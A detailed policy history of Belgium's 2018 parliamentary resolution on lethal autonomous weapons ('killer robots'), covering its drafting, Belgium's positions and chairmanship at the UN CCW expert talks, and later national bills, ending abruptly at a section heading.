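# Belgium's 2018 parliamentary resolution on killer robots and its diplomacy at the UN weapons talks

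## The Geneva talks and what the Belgian parliament asked for in July 2018

On 19 July 2018 the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house of Belgium's federal parliament, adopted a resolution on "killer robots", the popular name for weapons that would pick out and attack people without a human making the decision. The Chamber asked the federal government to work for a worldwide ban on the use of these weapons and to ensure that the Belgian armed forces never deployed them. The obvious place to pursue a ban was Geneva, where states were already discussing the weapons under a UN treaty.

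That treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), concluded in 1980. The convention contains the general rules, and separate protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In December 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all of them and has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. The UN calls these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), roughly meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a legal definition.

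The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. States negotiated the treaties banning antipersonnel mines (Ottawa, 1997) and cluster munitions (Oslo, 2008) outside the CCW, after failing to reach consensus there on either weapon.

Belgium banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions at home before international treaties prohibited them. Buysrogge, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Proposition de résolution visant à interdire l’utilisation, par la Défense belge*, date the national bans to 1996 and 2006 and describe Belgium as the first country to adopt each. All sides drew on this history in the debate on killer robots. The greens and the socialists wanted Belgium to lead again by passing a national ban first, and the governing parties cited the two treaties in the preamble of their own text.

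### Two competing texts

Benoit Hellings and Wouter De Vriendt, MPs for Ecolo-Groen, the joint group of the French-speaking and Flemish greens, made the first proposal in December 2016. *Proposition de résolution relative à l'interdiction de la recherche, la production* (Hellings and De Vriendt, 2016) called for a ban on research, production, trade and use of "fully autonomous weapons". It took its definition from Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions: weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

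Hellings and De Vriendt based their case on the laws of war. They argued that a machine might be unable to tell a civilian from a soldier or to judge whether an attack was proportionate, and that nobody could say whether a politician, an officer, a programmer or a manufacturer would answer for an unlawful killing. Governments would also resort to force sooner, they argued, if they risked no troops. They worried too that the police might one day use such weapons on peaceful demonstrators. They also presented the views of the weapons' supporters, who expected fewer dead soldiers, lower costs, faster analysis, and robots that would not attack civilians out of fear or anger.

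The Chamber's defence committee discussed this proposal four times between May 2017 and May 2018. Its rapporteurs, Vandenput and Thiery (2018), recorded in *Proposition de résolution visant à interdire l’utilisation, par la Défense belge* that nobody defended killer robots but almost everyone had another concern, which for the governing parties was research. Peter Buysrogge of the N-VA, the Flemish nationalists, asked for a hearing with scientists and ethicists before taking a position, and the greens agreed.

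### The hearing of December 2017

Eight speakers appeared before the committee on 6 December 2017. The first, Nicolas Lange of the Defence Ministry's legal directorate, said Belgian Defence did not favour a ban. Lange argued that the weapons did not exist and might never exist, that existing international law was sufficient, and that a human could always be held responsible for what a system did. Lange also said that a ban imposed in advance might damage civilian technology, and that states were not united behind a complete ban. Defence had its own commission to review the legality of new weapons, as the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires, and Lange said Belgium would never use a weapon that broke national or international rules.

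Lange also listed the features that, in Belgium's view, define a fully autonomous weapon, a subject on which Belgium had submitted a working paper to the Geneva talks. Such a weapon would find its target and decide to use lethal force with no human involved. Nobody could switch it off or take it over by remote control, and it could redefine its own mission. Its behaviour would be poorly understood, and the line of authority between human and machine would be unclear. This is a very narrow definition. Lange said that the military would never accept a chain of command that was unreliable or hard to see, so the definition covers only weapons that the armed forces already did not want.

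Georges Heeren, speaking for the technology and defence industry (Agoria/BSDI), argued instead that the greens' definition was far too wide. Heeren said that Belgian navy ships already carried missiles that could select their targets, and that by the same logic a police dog released into a riot would count as an autonomous weapon. Heeren wanted regulation and certification, arguing that the technology would arrive anyway because civilian firms and universities were developing it.

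Denis Jacqmin of GRIP, a Belgian peace research institute, warned that a wide definition may ban existing systems that nobody objects to, while a strict one may ban systems that will never exist and leave the actual problems unsolved. Jacqmin thought the Red Cross definition the most workable. It covers autonomy in a weapon's "critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of targets, but not autonomy in navigation or supply. Jacqmin also doubted that the CCW was the right forum, given what had happened there with mines and cluster munitions. Lange had a similar doubt and thought a separate arrangement would be easier.

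The academics were mostly on the other side from Lange and Heeren:

- Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher at Delft, supported a ban because the risks were too high for the time being, and noted that states can always lift a ban later. The presence of a human somewhere in the process was not enough, in this view; that person had to understand the system and be able to intervene.
- Danny De Schreye, who had worked on artificial intelligence in Leuven for 35 years, argued that a machine allowed to decide to kill must also be able to decide not to, and that this takes moral judgement which nobody knew how to build.
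- Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher in Vienna, argued against the use of such weapons but saw little sense in a purely national ban, above all in military matters.
- Bram Vanderborght, a roboticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, fully endorsed the greens' proposal, with one large reservation. A ban on use would work much better than a ban on research, since it is easier to check and easier to delimit in law, and it makes the research less attractive anyway.

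Daniel Kayser of the Dutch peace organisation PAX agreed that an international ban would be most effective, but described national bans as an important step towards one. Kayser favoured banning the assembly of component technologies into a weapon, but not the technologies themselves.

De Vriendt told the committee that 88 Belgian experts in robotics and artificial intelligence had signed a letter calling on members to support the greens' proposal. The letter mattered to the argument about research because its signatories were the people a ban would supposedly harm. De Vriendt also cited an Ipsos poll in which 63% of Belgians opposed killer robots.

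Buysrogge and colleagues later summed up the hearing as a consensus against killer robots and in favour of research. That summary is fair, since even Vanderborght and Kayser did not want to stop the underlying science, but it leaves out the split over a ban. The ministry that would have to carry out any promise never to deploy such weapons had come to the committee to argue against a ban.

### From the greens' text to the majority's

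After the hearing, the greens softened their proposal with amendments that replaced "research" with "development" in the title, exempted civilian research, and limited the ban to weapons "without meaningful human control over their critical functions". They also rewrote the central request, which now asked Belgium to call in Geneva for negotiations to start on a new CCW protocol, with a preemptive ban on development, production and use.

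This did not satisfy the majority at the meeting of 30 May 2018. De Vriendt told the committee that research was unacceptable if it led to the development of a killer robot. Buysrogge later asked whether the amended title meant that the greens accepted such research and objected only to development. Hellings compared the issue to nuclear technology, where civilian use is widely accepted but the spread of weapons is not, and said that the greens wanted to ban the development of the weapons, not of artificial intelligence as such. His reply did not answer the question about research, so the amended text was less clear than its drafters believed, and the majority had a point. Tim Vandenput of the Flemish liberals, Open Vld, said that nobody can stop technological development and that it would be better to wait for an internationally agreed definition. Several speakers called for more consultation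 to reach a common text.

On 15 June six members of the four governing parties (the N-VA, the Christian democrats of CD&V, and the liberals of Open Vld and MR) signed a much shorter rival proposal. The committee took it up on 4 July and decided by 9 votes to 2 to work from it instead of the greens' text. Hellings complained that the majority could have amended the existing proposal, which the greens had always offered to adapt. Stéphane Crusnière of the francophone socialists called the new one a step backwards.

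### The four requests

The Chambre des représentants de Belgique adopted the four requests exactly as the majority had drafted them. They make up the operative part of its *Résolution visant à interdire l’utilisation, par la Défense belge, de robots tueurs* (2018).

Under Request 1, the government was to take part in international working groups, especially in the CCW, to work towards an internationally recognised definition of killer robots and to determine which weapons would fall into that category in future. The greens' version had set a protocol as the goal of the talks and called for Belgium to press for negotiations. The adopted request mentions neither negotiations nor a protocol, so a government could satisfy it by attending the Geneva talks and contributing to the discussion of definitions.

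In request 2, the Chamber asked the government to campaign in international forums, with like-minded countries, for a worldwide ban on the use of certain weapons, which the Dutch and French versions describe differently. The Dutch text reads "volledig geautomatiseerde 'killer robots' en gewapende drones" ("fully automated 'killer robots' and armed drones"). "Fully automated" could describe both the robots and the drones, or only the robots. If it describes only the robots, the Chamber asked for a worldwide ban on all armed drones, including those that a pilot flies by remote control. In the French text, "robots tueurs et de drones armés totalement automatisés", the adjective follows the drones and clearly applies to them, so the ban would not cover ordinary armed drones.

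| | Dutch text | French text |
|---|---|---|
| Position of "fully automated" | before "killer robots" | after "armed drones" |
| Killer robots | fully automated ones | all, or fully automated ones |
| Armed drones | all, or fully automated ones | fully automated ones only |

The narrow reading is better because it is the only one that fits both the Dutch and the French. Buysrogge, the lead author, also paraphrased the request in committee as covering "automated killer robots and automated armed drones", repeating the adjective. The Dutch is probably the original, since Buysrogge is Dutch-speaking and the French wrongly dates the Oslo convention to 2018. Some of the surrounding text favours the wide reading. The title mentions armed drones without any adjective, and two recitals cite UN and European Parliament resolutions about drones that humans already operated.

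The Chamber's phrase "fully automated" is also a problem. At the hearing, Lange had urged members to distinguish automation from autonomy. Jacqmin had explained that an automated system, like many existing missiles, follows a programme and reacts predictably, whereas an autonomous system receives a task and nobody can foresee exactly how it will carry it out. The worry was about autonomous systems, but in Jacqmin's terms "fully automated" describes the less worrying kind. The Chamber probably meant what the greens meant by "fully autonomous", but its wording does not show this.

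Request 3, the only one that needs no foreign partner, asked the government to ensure that Belgian Defence would never deploy killer robots in military operations. It does not mention drones, although the resolution's title does. Hellings had asked whether the new proposal was linked to the approval in February 2018, by the committee on military purchases, of a file on buying drones that could carry weapons. The committee report on the proposal records no answer, and the issue came up again with a later vote on arming drones. The request also leaves out the police, though Hellings had brought them up repeatedly. How much the request restricts Belgium depends on the definition of killer robots, which the resolution does not supply. Under the description Lange gave at the hearing, Belgium could keep the promise almost without effort.

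Request 4 asks the government to support the development and use of robot technology for civilian purposes. It responded to the liberals' and nationalists' fear that research would suffer. Richard Miller of the MR also argued that, by mentioning only civilian purposes, the drafters had made clear that they excluded military ones.

### Whether "ban" covered production and research

Hellings objected mainly that the new text banned only use, and that at home it bound only Defence, and only in military operations. A Belgian company or university could therefore develop a killer robot and sell it to somebody else. He thought it made little sense to campaign for a worldwide ban while declining to adopt one at home, and compared this to Belgium discussing a ban on nuclear weapons while such weapons stood on its soil. Alain Top of the Flemish socialists, sp.a, noted that the requests did not mention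 production, research or possession, and asked why these could not simply be included, as they had been in Belgium's ban on landmines.

Hendrik Bogaert of CD&V replied that the word "ban" covered use, production, and military research and development, and he repeated this when Top pressed him. Buysrogge argued that a worldwide ban on use "of course" included production, and that a promise never to deploy such weapons obviously ruled out buying or owning them. Miller went further, saying the resolution would make it impossible to export killer robots from Belgium.

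The wording supports Hellings and Top. Request 2 asks for a ban "on the use" of the weapons, and request 3 forbids Defence to deploy them. Texts intended to forbid production normally mention it. The full title of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which De Vriendt had cited to the committee, lists development, production, stockpiling and use. The greens' title had also listed four activities, and the majority kept only one. The majority's stated purpose supports Hellings and Top too. Buysrogge and colleagues wrote that they did not want to slow research and innovation, only to prevent Belgian Defence from using the results to kill people in war.

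Moments before giving this answer, Bogaert had told the committee that the majority filed a new text because members disagreed about research and development. A proposal written to get around that disagreement can hardly have settled it with the single word "ban".

Buysrogge's claim about possession is better supported. An army that may never use a weapon has no good reason to buy it, so request 3 implies at least something about procurement, though nothing about a manufacturer with foreign customers. Miller's claim about exports is even weaker, because Belgium's regional governments license most arms exports and the Chamber addressed its requests only to the federal government.

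A ban on use was still a reasonable choice. Vanderborght had given good reasons for preferring one, and the majority could have used them to defend its text as it stood. Instead, its spokesmen told the opposition that the text already contained what the opposition wanted. Those assurances are on record, and a later parliament could hold the parties to them politically, but they are not in the resolution.

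### The votes, and what a resolution can do

On 4 July the committee unanimously approved all the recitals and request 1. Requests 2, 3 and 4 each received 9 votes, with 4 abstentions. The whole proposal passed by 9 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, and the greens' text and its amendments lapsed. In plenary on 19 July, 126 members voted in favour and 12 abstained.

Some later reports wrongly describe the resolution as unanimous or date the vote to 27 June 2018. Twelve members withheld their support in plenary, and one had voted against it in committee. The majority's proposal is dated 27 June, but the Chamber voted on it three weeks later.

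The resolution did not oblige the government to do anything. In the Belgian system a resolution is a request from the Chamber to the government, and in the operative part of this one the Chambre des représentants de Belgique "asks" the federal government to do four things. It sets no deadline, requires no report back and provides no penalty. A minister who ignored it would face questions in parliament and perhaps some embarrassment, but would break no law. Vandenput and Thiery record that Hellings, co-author of the greens' text, stressed at the hearing that it too was a proposal for a resolution, not a bill, and was meant to push the government in a certain direction.

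Belgium had banned landmines and cluster munitions by statute, and both sides often cited those bans as precedents. In 2017 De Vriendt had asked for national legislation to ban autonomous weapons too, but the July 2018 resolution did not change Belgian law.

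## Belgium in Geneva from 2018 to 2021: definition, common ground and the chair

When the Chamber asked the government to work towards a definition of killer robots, Belgian diplomats had already been doing so for eight months. In November 2017 Belgium submitted a paper called "Towards a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems" to the first session of the GGE. It is one of ten working papers in *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, part of the archive of the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will. Three weeks later Nicolas Lange of the Defence Ministry presented Belgium's narrow definition to MPs. Among other criteria, a weapon met the definition only if nobody could switch it off.

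In 2017 the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, cited the Belgian and Dutch papers and argued that a working definition would prevent misunderstandings about which systems the group was discussing. *Crunch Time* (Kayser and Beck, 2018), a survey of European positions for the peace organisation PAX, reports that Belgium argued similarly in April 2018, saying the talks could not go further without agreement on a conceptual framework.

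Other governments saw a risk in this. Switzerland warned against a rigid list of cumulative criteria that no weapon would ever meet, a description that fits Lange's list well. Estonia argued that states should first agree on a policy and then base the definition on it. The search for a definition also suited states with very different aims, but the 2017 session ended without one. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, lists the United States and Russia with Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland among the states that wanted to identify the weapons' central characteristics. Acheson (2017), reporting from the session in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, wrote that most states there already considered a legally binding instrument the best option.

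Belgium also told the April 2018 session that the discussions should leave out weapons whose autonomous functions are not lethal and weapons that are automated or partly automated. Three months later the Chamber asked for a ban on "fully automated" killer robots and drones. Unless the Chamber meant "autonomous", part of its request fell outside what Belgium was willing to discuss.

### August 2018: a declaration instead of a ban

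The GGE met again on 27 August 2018, less than six weeks after the vote in Brussels. Belgium spoke on each of the following four days, according to the speakers' lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

Delegates were considering two concrete proposals. Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty that would guarantee meaningful human control over the selection and attack of targets. France and Germany proposed a political declaration, which would state principles without creating legal obligations. On 29 August Belgium called the Franco-German options the most realistic way forward. It wanted a declaration "that aims at excluding any introduction of unacceptable autonomous weapon systems", based on the principles that humans bear the final responsibility for the choice of weapons and must exercise sufficient control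 over them. Belgium added that this did not exclude other political or legal options once the debate had matured.

So at the first session after the resolution, Belgium neither called for a ban nor sided with Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which thought any concrete measure premature. Its position was typical for a European government. Kayser and Beck count 11 of the 19 European states that spoke in 2018 as supporters of a political declaration, and only Austria, the Holy See and Liechtenstein as insisting on a legal instrument.

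Calling the declaration "most realistic" was a fair forecast, because a negotiating mandate needed consensus and the British delegation would not accept such a mandate, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN. But the Chamber had asked the government to campaign for a ban with like-minded countries, and three countries had just proposed a treaty. Belgium could have backed their proposal as the goal and the declaration as a first step, which is how several governments described the declaration.

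Kayser and Beck mention the Chamber's resolution in their introduction, but none of the Belgian statements they quote refers to it. They quote only extracts, so a delegate may have mentioned it elsewhere. The reasons Belgium gave in those extracts concern law, ethics and feasibility.

Belgium's 28 August remarks on human control are harder to reconcile with the promise that Belgian Defence would never deploy killer robots. Belgium distinguished "control by design" from "control in use". It said a human should set the area in which LAWS operate and be able at any time to deactivate them or return them to remote control. LAWS in autonomous mode should be programmed to assess the law, or help assess it, while a human at least monitors the process. These are conditions for using LAWS, and they imply a wider meaning of the term than Lange's, because a weapon that nobody can switch off could never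 meet them. If LAWS and killer robots are the same thing, Belgium was explaining how armed forces might acceptably use weapons that the Chamber had asked Belgium's own forces never to use. The two positions are compatible only if killer robots are a subset of LAWS, and in August 2018 Belgium had not yet defined that subset.

### The 2019 paper with Ireland and Luxembourg

It did so in March 2019, in a food-for-thought paper (an informal contribution to the discussion) written with Ireland and Luxembourg. Kayser and Beck (2019), in *Convergence?*, reproduce its main passages. The three governments listed four characteristics that would raise serious legal, humanitarian or ethical concerns in a lethal weapon:

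- It can complete a targeting cycle that is meant to end in lethal force with no human involved.
- It can switch itself to lethal mode.
- Nobody can interrupt or deactivate its autonomous mode.
- It can redefine its own mission or objective.

Any one of these characteristics would be enough to make a weapon problematic. This differs greatly from Lange's description, which combined similar features to describe a single weapon. The first characteristic alone comes close to the greens' 2016 definition, which the Belgian defence industry had called far too wide because navy missiles might meet it. Belgium could still answer that such missiles are automated and not autonomous, but much now depended on that distinction.

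The paper's proposals were more cautious than its list. It proposed that all states review the legality of new weapons, as Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires of its parties. It also suggested that states could adopt "a strong political declaration and/or a dedicated international legal instrument" within the CCW. The three governments named prohibition as their common objective, but wanted states to agree on the weapons' characteristics before seeking consensus on how to prohibit them.

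In the debate that month Belgium said that legal reviews were useful but insufficient. Lange had told MPs in 2017 that existing international law was enough, a view that the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom still defended in Geneva. Belgium no longer held this view. In August it had treated a legal instrument as something for later, but in March it presented one as an equal option alongside the declaration. Belgium also called it undesirable for an autonomous weapon to leave people unsure when, where and why it would attack, and noted that long missions over large areas increase this uncertainty.

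The four characteristics identify weapons to prohibit but leave open what should happen to the rest. The two-tier approach, which Belgium later adopted as one of its main themes, covers both groups. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a slide presentation by Sigurd Schelstraete of the Belgian foreign ministry, describes the tiers. In the first, states prohibit LAWS that inherently cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. In the second, they regulate all other LAWS. The approach does not settle the legal form, which could be a treaty, a political declaration, a code of conduct or some combination.

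How far the two tiers meet the Chamber's request depends on where the line between them falls. If the first tier covers only weapons that could never be used lawfully, the ban adds little to existing law, which the Netherlands argued in 2019 already prohibits fully autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The ban would still have some value, because it would stop each government from judging for itself what the law prohibits. If the first tier covers every weapon with one of the four characteristics, the ban is roughly the one the greens wanted.

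### Reynders's reason for moving slowly

Didier Reynders, then both foreign and defence minister, explained the Belgian approach in a press release shortly before the March 2019 session. According to The Brussels Times, he called the weapons a humanitarian and ethical problem and said the first challenge was to agree internationally on what counts as such a weapon. The government hoped that states would eventually agree on an approach with broad and diverse enough support to have a real impact.

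The worry behind this is that a treaty might bind only countries that never intended to build the weapons. The United Kingdom shared it and drew a harsher conclusion, telling the same session that a legal instrument would fail to attract the states best able to exploit the technology and so "would have no practical effect". Kayser and Beck reply that major powers often stay out of weapons treaties, but that the treaties still influence their behaviour by creating a new norm. The usual examples are the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Sweden had pointed out in August 2018 that armies had used those weapons for decades and everybody could see what they did to civilians, while nobody could show comparable evidence about autonomous weapons.

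Reynders had a good argument for seeking a broad coalition, but it does not justify the CCW's consensus requirement. A treaty that a large and varied group of states negotiated outside the CCW might pass his test without consensus. Belgium nevertheless kept its proposals inside the CCW.

PAX's assessment of Belgium in 2019 was mildly favourable. Kayser and Beck named Austria as the champion of a treaty and put Belgium, with Ireland, Luxembourg and Switzerland, among the states that acknowledged a treaty as a possible option. They also quoted Belgium's call for "tangible results" as an example of European impatience with the talks. Their assessment seems about right, since Belgium now treated a treaty as an option but was not campaigning for one.

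### The eleven guiding principles and the 2020 commentary

In 2018 the GGE agreed on ten "possible guiding principles", including that humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and that developers should assess and reduce risks. The group added an eleventh in 2019. As Digital Watch's record of the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, summarises it, the interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of LAWS complies with international law. The parties to the CCW endorsed all eleven in November 2019.

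Belgium added the eleventh principle (Schelstraete). The Belgian Foreign Ministry's 2021 announcement, *Belgium to chair group of experts on the normative framework*, calls it the keystone of the future framework. The green MP Guillaume Defossé went further in the 2021 *Proposition de résolution relative à un traité international interdisant les systèmes d'armes*, describing it as the basis for keeping meaningful human control over the use of force.

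Kayser and Beck welcomed the added principle, since most states regard the human role as the central issue, but they found its wording vague and noted that it avoids the term "human control". Some delegations had refused to accept that term in the chair's report. Belgium had called meaningful human control "essential and central" in March, so the principle reflects what Belgium could get every other government to accept. "Interaction" is a much weaker word than "control", since even a soldier who activates a weapon and walks away has interacted with it. The principles as a whole add no new prohibitions to the law, and PAX thought them a worrying result after six years of talks.

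In 2020 Belgium joined a group of states in a commentary on four of the principles. Schelstraete mentions ten states, while *Areas of Alignment* (2021), by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, names nine: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand. Belgium was now working both with Austria, Brazil and Chile, which had proposed the treaty mandate it passed over in 2018, and with Germany, which had co-written the declaration it preferred. Unlike Austria, Brazil and Germany, Belgium did not submit separate comments.

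### The coalition agreement and the chair

The federal coalition agreement of 30 September 2020 raised the government's stated ambition. The new coalition included the greens, who had been in opposition in 2018. In a sentence quoted by Defossé, the coalition parties promised that Belgium would take the initiative to arrive at a regulatory framework for fully autonomous weapon systems, with an international ban as the aim. The Chamber had asked for a ban on use in 2018, but the coalition's promise was not limited to use. Taking the initiative also went further than taking part in working groups. Like the Chamber, the coalition parties did not define the weapons or set a deadline.

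Belgium's ambassador, Marc Pecsteen, became chair of the GGE on 15 April 2021. The group had just finished its delayed work for 2020 without agreeing on a substantive report, so the previous chair, Janis Karklins of Latvia, could issue only a summary. In it he listed points on which states might agree, for instance that commanders must exercise judgement over the context in which they use a weapon. He also set out four policy options: a treaty, a declaration, a compilation of existing law and good practice, and no new legal measures.

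The foreign ministry said that Belgium would deepen the discussion and seek consensus recommendations on a "normative and operational framework" in time for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, where the parties would assess the whole convention. The ministry's announcement does not mention a ban.

Pecsteen led three sessions between August and December and produced a draft final report. The group could not agree on conclusions, recommendations or even how to present its discussions. The result was a short report with another summary by the chair annexed. The summary covered humanitarian law, the responsibility of states and individuals, human-machine interaction and ways to reduce risk. Delegations' positions still ranged from a legally binding instrument to no further measures, according to Digital Watch.

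Because the group decided by consensus, the official outcome does not show who withheld agreement. Russia, Israel, South Korea, Australia and the United States are the obvious candidates because they had opposed concrete measures in 2018. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Russia as taking the floor 15 times on the last day, 8 December, India 8 times and the United States 7 times. Supporters of a treaty also spoke often that day, so the counts show which states were active in the dispute over the text but not what position each took.

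The Sixth Review Conference decided that the GGE should continue in 2022. Its new task included taking the CCW's existing protocols into account as an example, along with "other options", according to the heading of a working paper (United Nations, 2022). Supporters of a treaty could build on the reference to protocols, but the conference did not open negotiations.

### Could a neutral chair campaign for a ban?

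Belgium had agreed to chair the talks, and this conflicted with what the Chamber had asked of it. A chair who needs the consent of Russia and the United States cannot also lead the campaign against their position. On 4 May 2021, fifteen Belgian organisations, among them Amnesty International and Pax Christi Vlaanderen, urged the foreign minister to argue for a ban treaty within the CCW. Defossé and nine other green MPs wanted the government to negotiate with like-minded countries outside the CCW if consensus failed there, but a chair who threatened to do that would have undermined the talks he was running.

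Neutrality, however, explains only part of Belgium's conduct. It covers about eight months of the three and a half years between the resolution and the Review Conference, and Belgium already preferred a declaration in 2018, long before that period began. A chair also has influence that ordinary delegations lack, since he writes the drafts that everyone else must try to amend.

A country could still speak in the debates while one of its diplomats held the chair. In 2018 the chairman was an Indian ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, and India's own delegation spoke in April and August. Belgium, by contrast, appears only as chair in the lists for the September and December sessions of 2021. When Ireland spoke on 4 August for seven of the states behind the 2020 commentary, Belgium was not one of the seven. It may have lacked the staff to fill two roles, or Pecsteen may have judged that a visible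 Belgian position would lose him the trust of the sceptics. Either would be a sensible reason, but Belgium chose to stay silent. At home, opponents of a national ban also used the chairmanship as an argument for leaving Belgian law unchanged.

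## Attempts to put the ban into Belgian law, 2018 to 2025

The July 2018 resolution asked that Belgian forces never deploy killer robots, but it made nothing illegal. Soon after the vote, the Defence Ministry confirmed its interest in an Estonian-led project for a European ground robot, as The Brussels Times reported in *Ministry of Defence interested in robot project*. Major General Marc Thys, the land forces commander, wanted an "intelligent mule" for soldiers who sometimes carry 30 kilos or more. He acknowledged that the vehicle might be armed, but said the army wanted to avoid killer robots and respect parliament's decision.

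This did not breach the resolution, since an armed vehicle that a soldier controls remotely is not a killer robot under any definition that members had discussed. But the Chamber had not adopted a definition, so the army could judge for itself whether a more autonomous version counted as a killer robot. The Flemish socialists of sp.a wanted a law instead.

### A first bill, rejected in February 2019

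Belgium's weapons law of 8 June 2006 has a list of prohibited weapons, which already included landmines and cluster munitions. *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006*, a bill by Van der Maelen and Alain Top, proposed adding killer robots to the list, which would ban their manufacture, trade and use. In July 2018 the majority's spokesmen had assured Top that the word "ban" in their resolution already covered production, and the bill gave them a chance to put that into law.

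At the defence committee's meeting of 6 February 2019, Peter Buysrogge of the N-VA, lead author of the resolution, supported the principle of the bill but objected that it lacked the internationally recognised definition the resolution had called for. He feared that such a general ban would slow research, and thought a purely national one would have little effect. Tim Vandenput of Open Vld also wanted a more precise definition. Top offered to move the definition in the bill's explanatory notes (autonomous weapons that can select and attack a target "without meaningful human control") into the bill itself. The committee nevertheless rejected article 1 by 5 votes to 4 with one abstention, which defeated the whole bill, according to the committee report by Buysrogge (2019), also titled *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006*.

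Wouter De Vriendt of the greens had argued that a law was needed because Belgian diplomats had reportedly ignored the resolution in Geneva in August 2018. Buysrogge replied that the resolution's request never to deploy killer robots left little room for interpretation. This seems inconsistent with his objection to the bill, because both texts used the same undefined term. A law does need more precision than a political promise, since companies and individuals have to know what they may make and sell, but Top had offered to supply the definition.

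### The Verduyckt bill and the Defossé proposal

After the 2019 elections Kris Verduyckt, of the same party (since renamed Vooruit), filed the bill again with some changes, as DOC 55 0322. In its explanatory notes, he complained that Belgium had called in Geneva for a non-binding political declaration despite the resolution. The committee did not take up the bill until 5 May 2021.

Seven weeks later the green MP Guillaume Defossé filed DOC 55 2087, a proposal for a resolution on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. It concerned only what Belgium should seek abroad, unlike Verduyckt's bill, which would have changed what people in Belgium could lawfully make, sell and use. Defossé began with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 suspected that a missile warning was false and alerted his superiors instead of following the procedure for retaliation. The proposal aimed to ensure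 that there would always be someone like Petrov to weigh the context and decide. Defossé also pointed to Russia's plans for a unit of combat robots, and to a Human Rights Watch study of 97 countries that found most favoured a new treaty.

Defossé later told the committee that Belgium should have a mandate to negotiate the widest possible definition, to avoid loopholes. The N-VA preferred this text to Verduyckt's bill, but no vote followed. In April 2024, with the parliamentary term almost over, committee members still called the text a proposal.

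### The hearing of November 2021

The committee held a joint hearing on the two texts on 10 November 2021, three weeks before the last GGE session that Belgium chaired. The committee's report on the Verduyckt bill, *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006* (Ponthier, 2024), includes a full account of the hearing.

Major Dirk Naessens, a military attaché in Geneva and a member of Belgium's negotiating team, spoke for Defence. In 2017 the ministry had told MPs it did not favour a ban. Naessens now said Belgium was arguing for one, but only on "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning those designed to operate outside a responsible chain of human command and control. Naessens added that such weapons did not exist, that armed forces did not want them because they would be unpredictable, and that humanitarian law would already forbid them. Belgium wanted to regulate, not prohibit, weapons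 with autonomy only in certain functions.

Naessens told members that Belgium's definition was close to that of the Red Cross. His general description of autonomous weapons, as weapons that select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, was close to it, but his definition of the small group he wanted to ban was not. He rejected the term "killer robots" as legally meaningless and said that a ban by Belgium alone made little sense. Verduyckt asked what the international talks were for if the law had no gap. The same question applies to the ministry's objection, since a national ban on weapons that are already unlawful and that no army wants would have constrained Defence very little. Verduyckt's bill would have constrained it more, because a weapon can remain within the chain of command and still attack without meaningful human control.

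Frédéric Casier and Laura De Grève, for the Belgian Red Cross, called for a wider ban. They explained that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack, because the weapon fires when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". Some missiles, torpedoes and loitering munitions (which circle an area until they find a target) already work this way. The Red Cross wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately understand or predict. For all others, it proposed limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of force, with a human able to intervene.

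The Dutch and French versions of the hearing report differ on the Red Cross's position on national law. In the Dutch version, the Red Cross gave priority to an international framework but did not exclude stricter national rules. In the French version, it did not exclude national rules that would, for example, implement the international framework. Only the Dutch version clearly allows for Belgium acting first. But Casier and De Grève welcomed parliament's work on a national framework.

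Daan Kayser of PAX, speaking for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, was certain that Belgium should become the first country to ban developing and trading fully autonomous weapons. Kayser also credited Belgian leadership with moving other European countries, including Austria, towards a treaty. This overstates Belgium's influence, at least on Austria, which had proposed treaty negotiations in 2018, when Belgium preferred a declaration.

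Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons and the protection of civilians, agreed that countries ready to act should do so. She noted that the bill already covered weapons without meaningful human control, and urged members to add a specific ban on those that target people. In the text of her speech, *Leadership at the Belgian parliament on regulating autonomous weapons*, she argues that most states could accept this fairly easily, because few automatic anti-personnel systems are in use and states with sentry guns that can automatically fire on people choose not to use them that way.

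Several members wanted to exempt defensive weapons from a ban. Jasper Pillen of Open Vld asked whether Belgium could ban only offensive use and still allow systems that stop incoming missiles or torpedoes. Kayser replied that a defensive system can quickly become an offensive one, and Naessens agreed that the line was hard to draw. Buysrogge claimed that the 2018 resolution had clearly ruled out only offensive use of killer robots, but Request 3 of the resolution covers any deployment in military operations. Two years earlier, Buysrogge himself had said that Request 3 left little room for interpretation.

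Maaike Verbruggen, a specialist in weapons technology at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, questioned whether a human presence is enough. In 1988 American sailors shot down an Iranian airliner because, after earlier incidents, they distrusted a computer that had correctly identified it as civilian. Crews of Patriot air defence systems, by contrast, trusted their computers too much and shot down friendly aircraft. A law that only requires human involvement would not prevent either error.

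### A majority in April 2024, but no time

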